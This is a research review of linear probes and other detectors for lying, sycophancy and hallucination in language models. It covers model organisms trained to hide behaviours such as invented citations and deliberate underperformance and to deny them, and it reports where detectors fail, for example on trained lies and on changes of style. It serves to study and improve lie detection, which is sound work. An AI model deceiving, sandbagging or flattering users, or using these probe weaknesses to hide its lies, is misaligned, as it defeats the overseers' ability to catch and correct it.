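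Cho and colleagues' study of hallucination probes covers the widest range of model sizes, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 for the three GPT-2 models and 0.91 to 0.97 for the eight newer models. Among the newer models, AUROC did not rise steadily with size. It was 0.93 for the 1-billion-parameter model, peaked at 0.97 for a 3-billion one, and was 0.95 for the 14-billion one. Within the Llama family, it rose from 0.93 to 0.97 and then fell to 0.92 as size increased, although Cho and colleagues state that AUROC increases with scale within a family. The increase they cite for Qwen, from 0.94 to 0.95, is smaller than the variation between test splits.

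The jump at 1 billion parameters coincides with the change from GPT-2, a 2019 family without chat training, to newer chat models, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of size from that of chat training. The same jump appears when they train a probe on several datasets and test it on another. GPT-2 models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, while newer models scored between 0.73 and 0.91. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than a Mistral model with 7 billion.

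### Two ways to build a lie probe

The best-known lie probe comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried two training sets, one with opposite instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-play scenarios. They tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic settings, such as ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, and the AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They warn that it sometimes reacts to the topic of deception in text that isn't deceptive.

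Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the version of the probe trained on facts from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset with opposite instructions placed before them, and call it the Apollo probe. They cut off the last five words of each fact and train the probe on the last five tokens of what remains. To score a reply, the probe averages over all the reply's tokens except any reasoning the model wrote first.

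Reproducing one of the original results required copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the probe's cut-off from individual token scores pooled across all ordinary replies, when it should have averaged the scores within each reply first. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive role-play responses that the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%. The drop implies that the corrected cut-off is stricter, and that the original one flagged more than the intended 1% of ordinary replies. The error does not affect the published AUROCs.

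Cooney and colleagues also introduce the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's answer to a follow-up question. In the training data, a model has to name the country of a famous city after being told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The experimenters keep only cities whose country the model can name correctly, ask "did you lie in the last message?", and train the probe on the hidden state at the "yes" or "no". The model answers "no" both when it was honest and when it denies a lie, so the probe cannot succeed fully by recognising the word.

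Asking whether the model had been honest, or whether its answer was truthful, worked nearly as well as asking "did you lie?". The median score was 0.79 for each of these two wordings, against 0.82 for "did you lie?". This result doesn't show whether the probe detects lying or incorrect answers, because every lie tested was a wrong answer to a question the model can answer, and both explanations therefore predict the same result.

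### Capability rather than size

Cooney and colleagues' main test of prompted lying used trivia questions with 64 instructions to be honest and 64 that induce lies, for example through pressure or role-play. They compared the two probes with two detectors that do not read hidden states. One uses the method of Pacchiardi and colleagues, who ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a reply and run a classifier on the probabilities of its answers. The other is a second language model that judges the transcript, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer).

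They ran these detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and compared each detector's balanced accuracy with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The index combines a model's results on a set of benchmarks, so it measures capability rather than size. For all four detectors, balanced accuracy rose with the index. The rank correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

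In the ten models with an index below 20, the Apollo probe averaged 0.79 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.76. In the eleven models with an index of 42 or more, the averages were 0.88 and 0.87. Individual models can be much more or less capable than their size suggests.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
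| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1,000 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The two 4-billion-parameter models are the clearest evidence that capability matters, because they are the same size but the newer one has much higher scores. The relationship is loose, however. Kimi K2.6 has the highest index of all 31 models, yet the Did-You-Lie probe does worse on it than on the newer 4-billion-parameter model.

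Cooney and colleagues removed questions that a model could not answer, so the rise is not simply due to more capable models knowing more trivia. The judge scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which write no separate chain of thought, and at least 0.74 on the rest. Its correlation with capability is therefore partly due to weak models producing less text for it to judge. The probes' balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off set on ordinary chat, so a higher score could mean a clearer signal or a cut-off that happens to suit the test better.

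Other studies also find that detection improves with model size. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from FAR.AI, reports that detectors are stronger in larger models, both for Llama-3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen-3 (0.6 to 32 billion). Its data pair a truthful and a deceptive response to the same query. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models generate arguments for plausible but incorrect answers. Linear probes could not detect these arguments in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Probe accuracy was 70% to 80% in models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90% in versions trained to reason.

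The probes in *Caught in the Act* fail at 1.5 billion parameters, but Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for a Qwen model of that size. This difference would be surprising if both kinds of probe read the same property. However, Cho and colleagues supplied short answers, while the small models in *Caught in the Act* had to write deceptive arguments themselves and may have done it badly. A fair comparison would run both tests on the same model with the same questions.

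Boxo and colleagues also used iterative null-space projection to count deception directions, and found about 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. A stronger initial signal can also take more rounds to remove, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that deception takes up more dimensions in larger models.

### When the larger model looks worse

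In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, where the contrast comes from instructing the model to be honest or deceptive, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. These scores are too close to the maximum of 1 to show a trend with model size.

Kumar then changed the style of the material, for instance to pirate talk or Shakespearean English. According to Paper Notes' summary (2026), the average AUROC over eight styles was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. New probes whose training data included four of the styles scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the apparent decline with size came from narrow training data. The larger model's hidden states contained the signal, but the original probe had learned a direction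 that did not generalize across styles.

The choice of layer may also have contributed. Paper Notes lists the best layer on clean data as 33 of 34 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 27 of 62 in the 27-billion-parameter model. If the style tests used those layers, they compared the end of one network with the middle of another.

It is also uncertain what these probes detect. Paper Notes reports that 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, and that this made no difference to the AUROC. A probe that detected false answers should have missed those cases, so these probes may instead be detecting the instruction to deceive, which was present in those cases too.

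Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction. The stronger evidence is that probes for one kind of deception transferred badly to others. Kumar also cites the AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 from one dimension, but this was the dimension along which the hidden states vary most, whether or not deception causes that variation. The logistic regression probe, which also uses a single direction, scored 0.998.

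### When the lie comes from training

In all these tests of prompted lying, the instruction to lie is in the model's context, where a probe might detect it. Cooney and colleagues therefore also trained 13 models to lie without that instruction. These "model organisms", or models trained to show an unwanted behaviour, are versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Between them they have seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or deliberately failing maths questions in English. When asked about its hidden behaviour, each model admits it in its chain of thought but denies it in its reply.

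A model might produce such reasoning by rote, so the experimenters looked for the hidden belief in tasks unlike its training. One model organism believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it chose the feminine "contente". On such tasks, the gender models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on their belief 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. These results are better evidence of belief than most earlier model organisms offer.

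The two probes and the unrelated-questions detector all did much worse on the model organisms than on prompted lies, even though they were retrained on each organism. The table gives median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
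| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had kept only lies that were evident from the chain of thought.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the Did-You-Lie probe retains the most signal, which is true of balanced accuracy but not of AUROC, where it ties with the Apollo probe. The Apollo probe still ranks lies above honest answers three times out of four, and much of the collapse in its balanced accuracy comes from a misplaced cut-off. For instance, a detector that flagged 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52 however well it ranked the rest.

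The Apollo probe may fail for reasons other than training. When the experimenters gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the gender secret through an instruction, the Apollo probe again scored 0.5 and the unrelated questions scored 0.51. Both of these methods fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so it alone seems to do worse because of the training, possibly because the trained models learned to deny their behaviour when asked and the probe depends on asking.

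The subject of the lie may also matter. A model that denies knowing the user's gender is making a false claim about itself. The Apollo probe was trained on scientific facts and the unrelated-questions detector on answers to science questions, so neither was trained on this kind of lie. A truth direction for facts about the world might not detect it, even in a model that represents those facts clearly.

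All 13 model organisms come from two closely related models of the same size, so nobody yet knows whether trained lies also become easier to detect as models grow more capable.

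## One probe across kinds of truth and kinds of lie

If a model represents truth in only one way, a probe trained on one kind of material should also work on very different material. Two research groups tested this for correct and incorrect answers and reached opposite conclusions, though their measurements differ less than their conclusions do. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) concluded that each task has its own truth direction. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found signs of a single flat boundary that works across tasks.

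### One boundary, or one for each task

Azizian and colleagues had chat models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They used a language model to grade the answers and trained a separate logistic regression probe on each dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes for general-knowledge questions worked on each other's datasets, but probes for biology and mathematics transferred badly. A probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh, and a more flexible network of 16 small classifiers did no better.

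They attribute these failures to the angles between probes. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. But random directions in a space this large have cosines close to 0, so 0.4 would be a substantial overlap. The cosine also predicted transfer only loosely, with a correlation of 0.59.

They also argue that the directions are orthogonal because a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. The result can't show this, because seven identical probes would add up to the same direction and pass the test perfectly. They reason that overlapping directions would interfere when added, but only opposed directions do.

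The models wrote these answers themselves, so each probe may also have learned which questions are difficult for the model. A difficult arithmetic problem has little in common with an obscure question about biology, so the probes could differ even if the model represented correctness the same way for both.

A correctness direction can work on another benchmark even when it has a low cosine with the direction learned there. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computes directions for several multiple-choice benchmarks as mean shifts between correct and incorrect answers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions for ARC (school science questions) and for biology questions from MMLU (a broad exam benchmark) had a cosine below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the ARC direction was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the biology questions than using the model's own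 probabilities. The biology direction, learned from only 10 to 30 examples, gave no improvement, so noise in it probably lowered the cosine.

Liu and colleagues first reproduced the failure to generalise. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on eight datasets from three tasks not used in training: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing a story or sentence. The mean-shift probe averaged 70% for LLaMA-2-7B-chat and 77% for Mistral-7B. Asking the models directly gave 65% and 59%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the data mattered more than the number of examples.

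Their answers were supplied, and GPT models wrote many of the wrong ones, so the probe may have learned general features of machine-written errors. That is unlikely to explain all of the transfer, because the LLaMA probe still got 83% right on SciQ, whose wrong options come with the dataset. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a similar check on Marks and Tegmark's simpler sentences. A classifier that was given only the wording of the number comparisons scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, while the probes that read hidden states scored 0.97.

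Liu and colleagues also found that logistic regression did worse on unfamiliar tasks, averaging 69%, compared with 79% when its training data included the test datasets. Both groups therefore found that a general probe misses some information. They disagree about whether it captures enough to call the boundary universal, and differences in their data may explain much of the gap in how well their general probes worked.

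### Hallucination detectors that recognise the task

A detector may fail on new data because it never measured correctness. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention and other internal signals. They used RAGTruth, the collection of responses written from supplied documents. Annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2-7B's responses that turned structured data into text, 52% of its question-answering responses and 46% of its summaries.

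A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71, almost the same as ReDeEP's 0.73. Within the data-to-text task, ReDeEP scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A logistic regression probe scored 0.80 on the whole collection but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. The same probe scored 0.51 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

More recent results are similar. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that neither its new method nor a linear probe transferred reliably after training on two of three datasets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* describes the signal as orthogonal across domains. These failures count against the detectors, but they are weak evidence that no common direction exists, because a probe that can score well by recognising the task may not learn a common direction even if there is one.

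### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues propose a compromise called the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one domain, and others in between. A probe trained on one dataset finds a mixture of these directions.

Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They added three existing honesty tests in which the model deceives in pursuit of a goal: concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming, and playing a role. They also built two datasets that were much harder for the probes.

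The first contains sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. The experimenters asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with the biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, except that the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement.

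Ying and colleagues' second dataset, which they call expectation-inverted, pairs Azaria and Mitchell's sentences with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A true sentence violates this instruction, so they label it a lie. But a lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and the model presumably believes most of these true sentences, so most of them would not count as lies. The dataset is more useful as a set of conflict cases, in which a probe that tracks literal truth and one that tracks obedience to the instruction should give opposite results.

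| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best separate probe |

Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others and to some of the honesty tests. On expectation-inverted lies, a probe that detected only literal truth would score near 0, and one that detected only obedience would score near 1. The actual score was about 0.55, which fits neither. In the opposite direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored 0.28, which is easier to interpret. It had learned to label true sentences as lies, and it partly applied this reversed rule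 to ordinary statements.

### A cosine that takes the data into account

Ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, but hidden states vary far more along some directions than along others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining dimensions and still classify almost every example in the same way. To correct for this, they use the Mahalanobis cosine:

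cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the directions of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the data have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the probe directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem almost opposed. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83.

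Four data points with these variances show why the second figure is more useful.

| Data point | Score along (1, 3) | Score along (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| (10, −1) | 7 | 13 |
| (−10, 1) | −7 | −13 |
| (−10, −1) | −13 | −7 |

The two probes always give the same sign, and their scores have a correlation of 0.83. The Mahalanobis cosine between any two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test data.

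Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Ying and colleagues leave the reason for this close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. Let δ be the mean shift in the test domain. If the test domain's own probe is the best linear one under the usual assumptions, its direction is w_B = Σ⁻¹δ, and the formula becomes

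cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·δ) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ))

The numerator is the distance between the two class averages along the transferred probe, and the first square root is the spread of the probe's scores. The second square root is the same for every probe tested on that domain. The cosine therefore measures how well the transferred probe separates the classes, as AUROC does. It shows that the low ordinary cosines were misleading, but it mostly restates the pattern of transfer rather than explaining it. Failed transfers, such as those of Azizian and colleagues, are still failures under this measure.

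### What a jointly trained probe can prove

The probe trained on all domains did well on every one, including sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Ying and colleagues conclude from this that some directions are common to all domains, and that probes trained on a single domain had failed to find them.

This does not follow if "common" means that the model uses a shared representation. Suppose true and false statements in domain A lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those in domain B at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on A uses the direction (1, 0) and scores everything in B as 0, so it does not transfer. A probe trained on both domains can learn the sum of the two directions, (1, 1), which scores every true statement as 1 and every false one as −1. It then classifies both domains perfectly, although they share no truth direction. With thousands of dimensions, the same construction works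 for many more than two domains.

The labels in the expectation-inverted data reverse literal truth, so the jointly trained probe in the experiment cannot be reading literal truth alone. A single linear probe can still fit both kinds of label. Suppose that true statements ordinarily move a hidden state along (1, 0) but, after the instruction to be dishonest, along (1, −2), and that false statements move it the opposite way in each case. A probe along (1, 1) then gives ordinary true statements 1 and false ones −1. After the instruction, it gives true statements −1 and false ones 1, which matches the inverted labels.

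A domain absent from training is a much better test. In the example, the direction (1, 1) would perform at chance in a third domain with its own axis. The 70% to 77% that Liu and colleagues found on unfamiliar tasks is therefore better evidence of a shared representation than a high score on all of the training domains. The 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth is better still, since that probe was trained on no empirical statements from this collection. There is no comparable result for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Ying and colleagues suggest that the universal directions may be superpositions of specific ones, and they expect new kinds of deception to evade even broadly trained probes.

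### What erasing directions adds

Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions by removing them in stages, a procedure they call Stratified INLP. It builds on iterative null-space projection.

1. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this until they had five general directions.
2. They did the same with groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
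3. They trained probes on one domain at a time, using what remained.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading responses. The directions from the last stage mostly worked well on their own domain and were near chance on others. This is good evidence that hidden states contain domain-specific information about truth.

Even though there are several general directions, each could still be a sum of domain-specific ones. Suppose a model represents truth in domain A along the first two of four axes and in domain B along the last two. The directions (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are perpendicular, and each classifies both domains, but neither corresponds to anything the domains share.

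In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes the linear information about one label while changing the hidden states as little as possible. After they erased one kind of truth, new probes for that kind performed at chance, as LEACE guarantees, but new probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own data. If all five kinds had used exactly the same direction, erasing one would have erased the rest. High transfer between two domains therefore doesn't mean that they have only one direction in common.

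This experiment is less informative about how different the directions are, because LEACE needs to remove only one direction for a two-class label. If another domain's mean shift differs even slightly from the erased one, a small difference between its classes remains, which a probe may be able to use when there is little noise. The selective failures of transfer are more informative. After an erasure, some probes still worked on certain other domains but no longer on the rest, so the erased direction had carried information shared by the domains where transfer failed.

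To summarise these patterns, Ying and colleagues fitted a model that assigns capacity to directions shared by different groups of domains. It assigned most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, not to a single universal one. The fit penalises total capacity, so one direction shared by five domains incurs a smaller penalty than five separate directions. This biases the fit towards shared directions over domain-specific ones, but not against a universal direction.

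### Why the general direction steers badly

The steering test used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, Ying and colleagues compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

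The sum in the two-domain example could explain this. If a factual direction helps with factual questions and a sycophancy direction hurts more than the factual one helps, a mixture of the two will hurt. In the experiment, the sycophancy direction did hurt more than the general one. But the questions tested only factual knowledge, which suits the factual directions, and there was only one general direction to compare with 14 specific ones. The effects were also small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by only about 1.05.

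Steering and detection results can differ for other reasons too. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. A probe for spontaneous deception scored 0.60 at that token, against 0.98 over the tokens of the response. Perhaps a direction at that token can push the model towards deceiving even when the hidden state doesn't yet indicate whether it will.

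### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham also measured the ordinary cosine between the directions for the two kinds of deception. It was 0.52 for invented facts and 0.44 for omissions, which Luikham interprets as a substantial shared component. Azizian and colleagues treated cosines just below 0.5 as near-orthogonal. Both descriptions can fit such values, because two directions can share a large component and still differ enough for a probe to fail.

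Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.92 on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious traces of instructed deception. Telling the types of deception apart was harder. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish invention, omission and honesty correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous inventions.

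A single probe does less well on a wider range of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained lie probes on Gemma 2 9B with many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, then tested them on ten deception datasets. The probe trained with the standard pair averaged an AUROC of 0.69, and the best single alternative averaged 0.72. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each pair by its score on the test data. Probes trained on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the hidden states contained much more information than any transferred probe used.

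Part of that gap comes from which of the available directions a probe uses. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B restricted to a few principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. With the right components, they transferred to three new deception datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. A language model that picked components by reading examples closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports and 25% on deliberate underperformance. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when a direction that would have worked exists, and a joint probe's success doesn't prove that there is a shared direction.

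### Sycophancy and a shared circuit

Post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into a chat model, seems to increase the separation between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. In two Qwen models, the probe directions moved apart in the same way only when the probes used stronger regularisation. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

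The sycophantic answers may also not be lies in the usual sense. The opinion of a user with a doctorate in the subject is some evidence, so the model may change its judgement instead of concealing it. A probe that reads the model's current judgement would then have no lie to detect. The model deferred to the user less often when it was confident in its original answer, which fits this explanation. But results were similar when the experimenters kept only originally correct answers, or only answers the model had given a probability above 0.5.

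Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and lying use the same machinery. An attention layer has many heads, each collecting information from other tokens. Pandey looked for heads whose output differs between two versions of a prompt. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the prompts for what Pandey calls factual lying, the model must say whether a statement is true or false.

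In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the most important heads were the same for both tasks. Random selection would produce an overlap of about one head. Pandey then traced individual connections by copying activations between runs. The connections' effects on the two tasks correlated at 0.993 in Gemma-2-2B, and a similar analysis of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, found correlations near 1.

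Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). The heads clearly help reduce agreement with mistaken users. But other parts of the model must be able to distinguish true statements from false ones, since accuracy should have fallen if the model depended on these heads to do so.

Two tasks can share heads without sharing a direction, because one head can write different information for each task. On prompts about opinions with no correct answer, many of the same heads were important, but the resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the factual one. The residual stream directions for sycophancy and factual lying had cosines between 0.44 and 0.73 in six models. Sycophancy probes scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

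Pandey attributes the weaker transfer found by Ying and colleagues to their type of probe. Pandey argues that a probe trained on the full residual stream also learns features specific to one task, while a mean shift captures only what the tasks share. But according to Pandey's appendix, the probes that transferred were logistic regressions on the residual stream, so the type of probe cannot be the whole explanation.

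The more important difference is in the labels. Pandey compares wrong and right claims by the user and reads the hidden state before the model replies, so the label doesn't depend on whether the model goes on to agree. Ying and colleagues compare answers that abandon the model's original choice with answers that keep it, and they read the hidden states over the reply. The overlap Pandey found shows that a model processes a false claim in much the same way when a user believes it as when it stands alone, which is close to a truth probe working on two kinds of supplied text. The model could still represent a sycophantic reply quite differently from other falsehoods.

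Pandey also trained two models to disagree with mistaken users. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, while the AUROC for transfer from sycophancy to false statements changed by at most 0.026. Because sycophancy fell with little change in probe transfer, the separation Ying and colleagues observed is less likely to be what makes chat models sycophantic.

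## Errors that look like knowledge from the inside

Language models answer questions about famous people correctly far more often than questions about obscure ones. A hallucination probe could therefore score well just by detecting whether the model is recalling something about the subject, even if the hidden states contain nothing about whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reveal recall.

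### One association, two answers

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name appears so often near "Chicago" that a model can use the same association to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They count only the second completion as a hallucination, but the first is also wrong, because Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere. The example works if "taught" replaces "studied", and the error doesn't affect their results because the experiments include no questions about cities.

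Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. To measure this, they ran the prompt again with attention to the name blocked, so that later tokens received no information from it, and compared the probabilities of the next token before (P) and after (Q). The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference:

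JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a 90% probability as Obama's birthplace, but 2% with the name hidden. If we group all other answers together, the divergence is about 0.69. For an unknown person, the model might give "Portland" 5% with the name and 2% without it, a divergence of only about 0.005.

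Wrong answers with a divergence above the average for correct answers are "associated hallucinations", and those below it are "unassociated hallucinations". Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

Associated errors resembled correct answers in several other ways. Their hidden states over the person's name had about the same norm as those for correct answers, while the norms for unassociated errors were up to 5% smaller in the middle layers. At layer 25, the last-token states of unassociated errors were still fairly similar to one another, with an average cosine of about 0.5, because the sentence template dominated them. The average was about 0.2 both among correct answers and among associated errors. Associated errors were also more common for better-known people. They made up 1% of answers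 about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of answers about those with the most, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%.

### Detection and refusal

The table gives the AUROC of five detectors for Llama-3-8B, each trained and tested on one kind of error against correct answers.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state over the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
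| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The scores at chance come from the two detectors that don't read the model's internal states. The best hidden-state probe reached 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information that separates associated errors from correct answers, but too little for a reliable detector. For the easier, unassociated errors, the last row shows that page views alone reach 0.87 without any access to the model, so most of the best probe's performance on these errors could come from how well known the person is.

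A single score for a whole benchmark can hide this difference. AUROC is an average over pairs, so a probe with scores of 0.69 and 0.93 would have an overall score of 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89, if the errors had their natural proportions.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to one kind of error and to keep its correct answers to other questions. When trained on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with 33% when trained on associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors had learned to recognise unfamiliar subjects. It treated the other two groups almost identically, refusing 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly and 28% of those that had led to associated errors.

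### What the cut-off decides in advance

Sorting errors by how much they depend on the name also sorts them by confidence. In the numerical example, the divergence for "Portland" is tiny partly because the model gave no answer a high probability. Associated errors are therefore likely to be confident, which helps explain why answer probability fails to detect them.

The further interventions that Cheang and colleagues present as independent support are not fully independent either. Corrupting the hidden states over the name had large effects on both correct answers and associated errors, but those states can influence the answer only through attention, which is the route the sorting step blocks. The evidence from page views is more independent. A different cut-off would also change both groups, and many correct answers fall below the current one, which is an average.

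None of this means that a hidden-state probe must fail. The probes were trained on equal numbers of correct answers and associated errors, so they could have separated the two if the hidden states represented truth clearly. But the last-token probe read the final layer, where the signal is often weaker than in earlier layers, and it read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written its answer. Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal at the tokens of the answer. The test may therefore underestimate what the hidden states contain once the model has written its answer.

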